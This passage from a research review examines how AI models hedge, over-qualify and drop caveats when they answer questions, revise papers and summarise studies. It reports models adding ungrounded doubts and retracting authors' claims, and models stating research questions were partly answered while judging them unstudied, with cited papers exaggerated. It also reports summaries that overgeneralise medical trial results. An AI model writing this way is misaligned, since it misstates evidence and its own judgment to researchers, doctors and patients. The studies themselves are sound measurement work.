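For the third group, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. This group accepted 34% of those moves, compared with 59% in the group that saw only the descriptions, and did about as well as people who could see the board.

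No real system has the correct answers to check against, so for the fourth group the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty. The researchers asked the model to estimate the probability that each piece was the right one, and added a hedge when those probabilities were spread widely enough across the pieces. This produced hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the wrong moves, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 87% to 49% on the correct ones. The researchers present the second drop, which rests on only 13 moves, as a description and not as a tested result.

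These hedges did so little good because they gave people very little information about which moves were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so the odds that a move was wrong were 64 to 36 before anyone saw a hedge. Among the hedged moves, the odds were 29 to 13. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. Over all 42 hedged moves, the hedges would have stopped a person from accepting about 4.6 wrong moves and 4.9 correct ones. With an AI that is right more often, hedges could stop people from accepting more correct answers.

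People couldn't correct for this because misplaced hedges looked the same as well-placed ones. They rated the AI's apparent confidence at 58.5 out of 100 when the hedges were accurate and 56.6 when they weren't. The hedges may also have affected whether people accepted the moves around them, but there is no consistent pattern. When the model failed to hedge a wrong move, acceptance of that move rose from 56% to 62%, which is consistent with the implied truth effect. With accurate hedges, however, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%.

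In all of these experiments, hedges lowered people's confidence in an answer or their willingness to accept it, even when researchers placed the hedges at random or on true answers. The effects varied in size and some were not statistically clear, but readers showed little ability to ignore unwarranted hedges. Whether a hedge helps therefore depends mostly on which answers the model attaches it to. A model that hedges more often but no more accurately will lower belief in its good answers as well as its bad ones.

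The same may be true outside experiments, though the evidence is weaker. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify people's replies to 368,644 chatbot answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of cases, people asked for support or disputed the answer. Both reactions were generally more common after answers with uncertain wording, and the association was slightly stronger for requests for support. But difficult questions may well lead to both hedged answers and follow-up questions. The records also don't show whether people checked a claim elsewhere or believed it a little less without saying so.

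### Reliance is not the same as perceived evidence

Nearly all of these studies measured whether people accepted an answer, checked it or thought it was right. They didn't measure inferred strength, which is how strong people thought the evidence was. Someone can easily accept an answer while misjudging the evidence for it. For example, a parent who reads the MMR answer with the balancing clause may still have the child vaccinated but come away thinking that the evidence is shaky, and a study of reliance would count that answer as a success.

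The experiments on factual questions and puzzle moves also used an answer key, so a hedge on a correct answer counted as a mistake. This scoring works for capital cities but not for ongoing research. If the only evidence for a supplement is one small trial, "it may improve sleep" is the right wording today, even if ten later trials show that it does.

Asking how confident an answer sounds doesn't solve the problem. In the puzzle study, an accurate hedge lowered the AI's apparent confidence by 50 points but lowered people's estimate of the chance that the move was right by only 17. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how models rewrite scientific findings, had people judge which of two texts expressed a claim more confidently. This measures wording well, but it doesn't show how much evidence readers think there is. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes the strength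 of a claim from the support for it.

Other work from 2026 also leaves the question unanswered. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's output. Marks on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more, and marks on the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and run fewer searches. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), the readers were AI models. In 84% of cases where an answer did not say plainly that the research question was open, they advised researchers to explain what was new about the project. The figure was 23% when the answer did say so. Whether people would react the same way is unknown.

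Two studies come closer, because they asked people how credible a text was. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through a chain of 100 AI relays, each of which shared the important parts with the next. Texts that started with different degrees of certainty all ended up moderately confident, and hedges, quotations and sources tended to disappear. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts. A text can therefore seem more credible after losing details that would help readers judge the evidence.

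The closest study to this topic is *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), in which 432 people rated how credible and how widely applicable one-sentence research conclusions were. Each conclusion appeared as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Lay people found the general statements more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still.

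These sentences came from journal articles, not chatbot answers, and credibility is not quite the same as strength of evidence. The study also compared groups of readers with each other, without an independent rating of the evidence behind each conclusion, so the gap between lay people and scientists could mean that the lay people believed too much, the scientists believed too little, or both. No experiment so far seems to have asked readers of AI answers how strong the evidence is and compared their ratings with those of people who had assessed it.

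## Doubts that models add without support

Readers can rarely ignore a misplaced hedge, so it matters how often models add unfounded caveats. Two studies from late 2026 measured this in research writing, where the papers show what the evidence is. In one, models revised published paragraphs and added doubts about the original findings. In the other, models made new research questions sound partly answered, although the same models classified those questions as unstudied when they had to answer yes or no.

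### Qualifications in revised papers

For *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Junchi Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers posted online before ChatGPT's release, so no chatbot had helped write them. Twelve models, eight of them OpenAI's GPT models, revised each paragraph to withstand peer review. Each model received only the paragraph and a note on where it appeared in the paper.

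A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared every sentence with the original paragraph. It counted a sentence as an ungrounded qualification if it did one of these things:

- It said what the results do not show, as in "these gains do not by themselves establish that...".
- It raised a limitation or an alternative explanation that the original didn't contain.
- It restricted a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

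The main measure is a simple rate:

ungrounded qualifications per 100 words = 100 × (number of such sentences) / (number of words)

The judge also listed the authors' 482 claims and recorded how each rewrite changed them. A claim counted as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings. It counted as retracted if the rewrite presented it as false, never shown, or true only in a narrower form. The retraction rate is the share of all claims that were retracted.

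| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, result paragraphs | The same, discussion paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 15% | 0.6% |
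| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

In the result paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra wrote an ungrounded qualification about every 77 words, while the authors had written one about every 2,500 words. It also retracted at least one claim in about 40% of those paragraphs.

One paper in the sample proposed ALTI, a method for finding which words in a text a language model relies on. The paper explained one of its results by saying that some datasets were simpler. GPT-6 Astra replaced this explanation with a statement that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret". Another paper mentioned earlier findings that 30–50% of the summaries in a certain kind of dataset contain unsupported facts. GPT-6 Astra deleted the figure and added four statements about what the evidence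 doesn't show.

The Anthropic and DeepSeek models got the same request and stayed close to the originals, which suggests that the request doesn't force a model to write this way. The rise within the GPT series is harder to interpret because GPT-5.1 and later versions ran with high reasoning effort, which may account for part of the increase over the two oldest versions.

The count of qualifications seems reliable. When the researchers planted 441 sentences of known type in the original paragraphs, the judge flagged 97% of the unsupported qualifications and 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations. The count of retractions is less certain. In a sample of 762 claims from rewrites, DeepSeek found 11 retractions and two other models found 17 each, but all three found the most in GPT-6 Astra's texts.

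### Requests that bring out the doubts

When the researchers asked only for polishing, all 12 models wrote between 0.02 and 0.06 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words across the four types of paragraph, about the same as the authors' 0.04. GPT-6 Astra wrote 0.03, compared with 0.94 when the paragraph had to withstand peer review. Authors who use models mainly for polishing may instead hedge too little, since *SciZoom* (2026) counted 22.8% fewer hedging words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use.

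The researchers then varied the request. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
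| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

The researchers considered whether the model was correcting authors who claimed too much or defending the text against an imagined critic. The figures give some support to both explanations. Mentioning a reviewer's concerns had the largest effect, but asking for accuracy without mentioning a reviewer led to about as many retractions as the peer-review request. Asking for claims "as strongly as the evidence warrants" reduced GPT-6 Astra's ungrounded qualifications from 0.77 per 100 words under the peer-review request to 0.39, which is still about ten times the authors' rate.

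Criticism made the newer GPT models retract far more claims. In another experiment, each model wrote a review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph to answer it. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the original claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18.3% and GPT-6 Astra 25.3%. Where one paper claimed that a network "has better stability properties", the revision read "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". The instructions ruled out new results, so narrowing the claim was almost the only way to answer a demand for more evidence. But Claude Opus 5.5 worked under the same rule and retracted only 1.2% after one round and 4.6% after three.

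A model that sees only one paragraph may also add doubts because the evidence is elsewhere in the paper. To test this, the researchers gave the models a sheet with a paper's method and all its reported results, including the unfavourable ones, and asked them to write the paragraphs. GPT-6 Astra still added the most ungrounded qualifications, with 0.52 per 100 words in result paragraphs and 0.98 in discussions. Judged against the same sheet, the authors' own paragraphs had 0.15 and 0.38, because the authors knew of limitations that weren't on it. The contrast with human writers is therefore much weaker than in the revisions.

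### Whether the caution was right

The full paper might still justify a doubt that has no basis in a single paragraph, so two PhD students read the papers and checked 58 claims in the rewrites GPT-6 Astra produced when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. The students did not know which model had written the rewrites. The sample included all 46 claims that the model judge had marked as retracted.

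Both students agreed that the rewrites had changed 48 of the claims, and both considered 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. How justified a change was depended heavily on the original claim:

- They agreed that 20 of the changed claims were overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and found all 20 changes warranted.
- They agreed that four were supported as they stood, and found all four changes unnecessary.
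- They agreed that 15 were explanations that the results neither confirmed nor refuted. They both found six of these changes warranted and four unnecessary.

They both counted 18 of the changes as retractions, far fewer than the judge's 46. Both found 13 of the 18 warranted and one unnecessary. The retraction of the ALTI explanation was warranted because that paper never separated the length of the texts from other differences between the datasets. An unnecessary change involved summaries for the journal *eLife*. The paper's readability scores confirmed that these summaries simplified the research more than others, yet GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

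So the most drastic changes were mostly justified. The check can't show how well GPT-6 Astra distinguishes good claims from bad ones overall, because the model had apparently retracted most of the claims in the sample.

The added qualifications fared worse. The students examined 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant qualification, much like a routine disclaimer, is true but tells a careful reader nothing new, often because the paper already limits the claim. It only wastes a careful reader's time, but someone reading quickly may mistake the repeated limit for another weakness in the evidence.

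### AI reviewers and human readers

AI reviewers do favor the qualifications. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acting as peer reviewers, scored the rewrites from 1 to 10. GPT-6 Astra's rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher on average than its polished versions. Even the GPT rewrites that the AI reviewers criticized as too cautious scored higher on average than the polished texts.

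Those two versions differed in more than their caveats, so the researchers had another model, Grok 4.7, cut only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 rewrites. The overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Some of this may be due to lost content, because the cuts made the texts roughly a fifth shorter. The overall score fell by 1.24 points where the cuts removed more than 23% of the words, but it still fell by 0.41 where they removed less than 15%.

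It was reasonable for the AI reviewers to give the heavily qualified rewrites higher scores for soundness, because the instructions defined soundness as a match between the claims and the evidence in the paragraph, and narrower claims are easier to match. But the reviewers also scored these rewrites higher for clarity, which is hard to reconcile with what human readers thought.

Four PhD students read 20 paragraphs revised by GPT-6 Astra, half of them in the polished version and half in the version that addressed a reviewer's concerns:

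| Rating | Polished | Addressing concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Ease of finding the main claim (1–7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The four readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, but they found the second harder to read and thought its authors were less certain. Four readers are too few to tell us much about readers in general. They also didn't see the trimmed versions, so other changes in the rewrites may have contributed. The drop of about one point in the authors' apparent certainty therefore isn't a measure of distortion, especially since many of the retractions were warranted and some of the drop was justified.

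Some kinds of caution lower the scores that AI reviewers give. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a more confident and a less confident style, and told it to leave the content unchanged. Each of the six AI reviewers in the study gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as it gave the hedged version the higher score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they tested gave lower scores.

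The two results may be compatible. The less confident papers contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, and many were vague softeners such as "appears" and "seeking to". The qualifications in the other study more often stated something specific that the results don't show. An AI reviewer could well mark down timid wording throughout a paper and still reward a sentence that answers a likely objection. But this is only a guess, because the studies used different reviewing models, and one used whole papers while the other used single paragraphs.

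### New questions that sound half answered

A model can also create doubt by exaggerating what earlier research has done. Scientists increasingly ask chatbots whether anyone has studied a question they want to work on. Zyskind tested how clearly three OpenAI and three Anthropic models answer, using 40 questions from papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. None of the papers had been public before July 2026, so the models hadn't seen them in training. The models could search for earlier research, but the search excluded the paper that answered the question.

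Each model answered every question twice, in separate sessions. In one session it gave an ordinary answer. In the other it had the same search results, but had to say yes or no and estimate the probability that someone had already studied the question. Two AI models then labelled the ordinary answers as "studied", "hedged" or "open". The reporting gap, in percentage points, is

reporting gap = (% of questions judged unstudied) − (% of ordinary answers that plainly say so)

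| Model | Judged unstudied | Plainly said so | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

GPT-6 Sol was asked whether earlier research had shown that a model can use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. Its ordinary answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When asked for a yes or no, it answered no and gave a 30% chance that an earlier study existed. The paper it had cited tested different privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

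GPT-6 Astra's 8% comes from a strict test, which counted an answer as "open" only if its whole description of earlier work fitted that status. Most of its other answers did acknowledge that the question was open, but described related papers as if most of the work had already been done. There are no answers by human experts to compare with, and a cautious colleague might well fail this test at times.

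The yes-or-no format also doesn't capture some genuine doubt. When every model received the same list of papers, GPT-6 Astra judged 95% of the questions unstudied but put the average chance of an earlier study at 25%, which justifies some hedging. But this doubt can't explain the whole gap. In a second set of questions, the models put the chance of an earlier study at 10% or less in 210 cases, and in 127 of those the ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

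A verdict that a model is forced to give may not be a settled opinion. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose the more novel of two research ideas. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its choice for more than half of the pairs. But "novel" is vaguer than "studied". On the second set, which included both studied and open questions, Zyskind's six models correctly judged whether a question had been studied in 89–99% of cases, with the two kinds given equal weight. A model that always answered no would have scored 50%.

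Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found a similar mismatch in novelty grades. Six leading models graded research ideas from 1 to 5 and mostly chose 3 or 4, although their explanations raised many of the same points as human experts did. In smaller open models, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning predicted reviewers' grades about 22% better on average than the best alternative method. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about an idea's novelty than their grades show.

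That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the classifier learned from reviewers' grades and may partly have learned how reviewers use the scale. Zyskind reached a similar score without access to internal activity, by combining the written ratings of six large models and learning where to put the boundaries between grades. But when both methods used the same small model, the classifier did better every time, so the internal activity does seem to contain extra information. Both methods did poorly, scoring about 25 out of 100 at best.

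### Why the doubt goes one way

Zyskind gave the six models questions that a published paper answers, along with that paper. In 88–100% of their answers, the models said plainly that someone had studied the question. Zyskind made the open questions by changing one or two core parts of these questions, such as the method or the outcome, and keeping only the new versions for which searches found no answer.

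A regular user could in principle learn from this pattern. With the original paper supplied, the models hedged on 61% of the open questions but on at most 3% of the studied ones, so a hedge was at least 20 times as likely when the question was open. But few users will know the status of enough questions to notice this, and most will probably take "substantially studied" at face value.

The doubt comes largely from the most similar paper. When Zyskind replaced that paper with one on the same general topic and kept the other three, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. For GPT-6 Astra it fell from 70% to 18%, although the model classified 5% of the questions as studied in both cases. Because only one paper changed, this is good evidence that its presence causes the hedging. The Anthropic models changed much less, perhaps because they often recalled the missing paper from training.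 Across all six models, removing a paper reduced hedging by 47 points if the model didn't recall it and by 14 points if it did.

Mentioning a similar paper is useful, since the researcher will need to read it, but the models exaggerated what such papers had done. In their answers to the 40 new questions, they presented a cited paper 43 times as answering the question or differing from it in just one core part. GPT-6 Astra independently checked these descriptions and found 34 of them wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they also rejected 31 of those 34.

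Some caution about calling a question open is reasonable, because a search can miss the paper that answers it. When Zyskind withheld such a paper, GPT-6 Astra plainly called the question open in 42% of its answers. A researcher who trusted those answers would have repeated existing work. "My search found no study of this" would be more accurate than "nobody has studied this", and just as clear.

### Larger gaps in more capable models

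Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers and compared the results with a public index of capability. More capable models judged more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.65) but had larger gaps between their judgments and what they reported (0.81).

Part of the second correlation follows from how the gap is defined. A weak model that mistakes open questions for studied ones can't have a large gap, and a few older models had negative gaps. But more capable models also tended to give a smaller share of plain answers on the new questions (correlation −0.75), which better judgment can't explain. Among the 16 current models alone, the correlation between capability and the gap was 0.59, with a wide confidence interval (0.07 to 0.89). The comparison doesn't show that capability causes the hedging, since the models also differ in training and default settings. In the revision study, too,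 the newest GPT model added the most doubts, but Claude Opus 5.5 added hardly any.

### Rebuilding the answer

Zyskind's AI readers more often advised researchers to explain what was new when an answer was unclear than when it was plain. The difference was 53 percentage points even on questions that had received both kinds of answer from different models. But only one of 240 answers led the readers to recommend dropping the project, and their estimates of the chance that an earlier study existed were on average 4 points higher than the answering model's own.

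So the readers mostly understood that the questions were open but still gave different advice, much like the people in the migraine experiment that Teigen described. It is also unclear how much harm the advice would do, because most researchers have to explain what is new about their project anyway.

To correct the answers, Zyskind used a fixed template to assemble new ones from the model's separate judgments. The template gives the yes-or-no verdict first, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, then the other papers as related work. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain answers on the new questions from 8% to 95%. Across all six models, each given the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%.

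The size of this gain isn't surprising, because the template prints the model's verdict. But it also prints wrong verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 judged only 82% of the questions unstudied when it had the shared papers, so only 82% of its rebuilt answers were right. Telling the models to begin an ordinary answer with their judgment helped much less, raising the share of plain answers from 52% to 63%, because the paragraphs that followed still made the question sound partly answered.

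Rewording the user's question worked almost as well as the template. On 30 open questions from the second set, 3% of GPT-6 Astra's original answers and 47% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's included a plain statement that the question was open. With the wording "Which published studies have addressed the following research question, and what did they find?", the figures rose to 80% and 90%, compared with 83% and 93% for the template. Asking "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps of any wording Zyskind tried, 98 points for GPT-6 Astra and 82 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

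It is less certain whether clearer answers lead to better decisions. When Claude Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna read the answers, the template hardly changed how often they advised researchers to explain their contribution (52% before, 49% after). They gave this advice less often where the original answer had been unclear, but more often where it had already been plain. When Claude Opus and GPT-6 Astra read the answers, the figure fell from 70% to 39%.

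## Qualifications that models drop

When models summarise or rephrase a text, they often leave out the words that limit its claims, so a tentative finding sounds firm or a narrow one sounds general.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared thousands of model summaries with the original texts. One text reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The table shows its conclusion, a summary by Llama 3.3 70B, and an invented headline based on that summary.

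| Step | Wording | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion of the trial (paraphrased) | In young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week improved blood sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks, but had no effect on body mass index. | – |
| Model's summary | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. | The dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks, the other treatments, the past tense and the result for body mass index |
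| Headline | "Dulaglutide controls diabetes in young people" | "Type 2", "improving" and "option" |

The summary leaves out "placebo" and "26 weeks", from which a doctor would know that the result doesn't show whether dulaglutide is better than another drug or what happens over several years. It also adds "safe", although the conclusion doesn't mention safety. The headline could mislead the parent of a child with type 1 diabetes, which is a different disease.

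The summary broadened the trial's narrow conclusion to "effective and safe". A program that counts hedges would miss this change, because the trial's conclusion contained no "may" or "possibly" for the summary to drop. Suppose assessors rate the support for the narrow conclusion at 90 out of 100 and the support for the broad claim at 60. A reader who rates the support for the broad claim at 90 has a distortion of +30.

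### Comparing two texts for certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'*, by Catarina Belem and colleagues, measures how a model's rewrite changes the certainty of a text. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

change = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

The main result is the percentage of rewrites that change how certain the wording sounds, which the paper calls "certainty distortion". It doesn't measure the gap between the strength readers infer and the strength the evidence warrants, so toning down an original that claims too much still counts as an error.

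The researchers first tried software that scores one sentence at a time, but it couldn't distinguish confident sentences from very confident ones. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts directly, without telling it which was the original. The model chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers favoured different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

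To check the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs of sentences, from a set of 240 pairs, for which sentence sounded surer. They agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, so the judge is a reasonable substitute for one annotator. But because people disagreed so often, many of the changes the judge detects are probably too subtle for readers to agree on.

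The judge also reports some changes that aren't there. In an early test with a simpler prompt, it reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. The lowest rates of change in the study are close to that 13% rate.

### What the rewrites changed

Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote each finding as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that raised or lowered the certainty.

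| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

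Claude Haiku, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, for both X-ray sentences and scientific findings. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific findings. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

Most changes were slight. If only the answers "Clearly A" and "Clearly B" count, the share of news rewrites with a change falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it, so the direction of the change is better established than the headline figure of 75%.

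Tentative findings changed the most. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain quarter of the findings, but lowered it for only 20–50% of the most certain quarter. In one original, the influence of colleagues and of a medical specialty's culture on decisions about antibiotics "appears to be" important. Claude Haiku wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them.

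Models drop qualifications partly because they are shortening the text, and a hedge is easy to cut. But several models still raised the certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length. A stronger verb such as "discovered" can raise the certainty without making the text shorter.

News style may also account for some of the changes. When the same judge compared the findings with real news reports about them, it found a change in 23.9% of comparisons, well below the models' 44–75%. The lower rate doesn't show that journalists are more careful than models, because the journalists had different instructions and may have known more about the research.

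Repeated paraphrasing made the X-ray sentences steadily more certain. Claude Haiku's version was more certain than the original in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and finally "are present", which turned a possibility into a diagnosis. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific findings, which may have left more for later rewrites to remove.

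### Larger models and longer texts

Several of the five models are small, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. The researchers also tested larger models on two of the tasks. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash still changed 69.5%.

GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of the findings, about as many as GPT-5.4-nano, but mostly in the other direction. It raised the certainty of 15.1% and so lowered that of the other 31.0%. For X-ray sentences, it raised the certainty of 16.2% and lowered that of only 2.8%. The tendency to sound too certain therefore varies by model and task.

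In longer texts, models changed the certainty of a smaller share of claims than in single sentences, but the changes were more one-sided. When the original five models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For whole X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2–5% of the claims. No independent annotators checked the judge on these longer texts, so the figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

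### From "worked in this trial" to "works"

A summary can also broaden a claim without making it sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in 4,900 summaries by ten models:

- General statements that drop the particular group or quantity. A trial found more blood clots with aspirin than with enoxaparin among patients having hip or knee surgery for osteoarthritis, and a summary said that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" after such surgery.
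- Present-tense claims about past results. Coffee "did not result in" more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and a summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them.
- Recommendations in place of descriptions. An abstract said that its results supported a Mediterranean diet for certain patients, and a summary said that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

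The table shows how often at least one of these appeared when models summarised 100 medical abstracts. One request asked only for a summary, and another also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
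| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models generalise more. The paper compares this to a person trying not to think of a pink elephant, but that explanation is speculative. The models may also have taken "inaccuracies" to mean only false statements, and a sentence that omits the dose or the trial's length isn't obviously false.

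Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. This is convincing for the older Claude 2, which gave a broad conclusion in 19% of its summaries, but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so in 40%. That is twice the rate in the abstracts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's, which the paper does count as significantly different.

The researchers also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models'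 summaries did, a little over twice as many. The human summaries did not differ reliably from the articles in this respect. Press officers, who have more reason to make research sound exciting, might have done worse.

Some of the broader conclusions may have been justified. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source, not with all the evidence on the question. A finding that many trials have confirmed can reasonably appear in the present tense, but if a model has only one abstract to work from, that abstract doesn't show whether such trials exist.

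In Peters and colleagues' experiment on one-sentence conclusions, people considered general statements more widely applicable than past-tense or hedged ones. People also found general statements more credible than hedged ones, but slightly less credible than past-tense ones. Removing "may" can therefore make the evidence seem stronger, while changing "worked" to "works" mainly makes the result seem to apply to more cases.

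The two studies disagree about one possible cause, the model's temperature, which is a setting that controls how random its wording is. In Peters and Chin-Yee, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, changes in certainty were more common at temperature 0 than at 1, and most of the extra changes were increases. Both results could be right, since one study measured breadth and the other certainty, but neither supports a general rule about temperature.

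### Limits that are missing before the model answers

Models sometimes omit a qualification because it is missing from the text they read. Many research articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have access only to the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly 14,149 articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the claim was similarly strong in all three sections.

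A faithful summary of an abstract can therefore sound more certain than the full article. But the ratings came from one model and the articles from one publisher. The model also rated all three sections in a single answer, so it may have scored discussions as more cautious just because they were discussions. Thelwall didn't test whether models that read only abstracts give more confident answers.

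Abstracts may themselves be losing caveats as researchers use models to write them. *SciZoom* counted fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts than before, while assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" remained as frequent. This would be expected if models mostly delete hedges without adding stronger claims, although other changes in how researchers write could have contributed.

AI answers can also omit limitations that are public. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*, examined the ten recently approved cancer drugs on which Medicare, the American public insurance programme, spent the most in 2022. Reviewers at the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had recorded 38 uncertainties about the drugs' trials. For nine of the drugs, they questioned how far the results applied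 to other patients. Some trials had no comparison group.

The researchers asked four models how well each drug works, and then whether anything about this was uncertain.

| Model | FDA uncertainties mentioned when asked how well the drug works | The same, when asked about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 of 38 | 8 of 38 |
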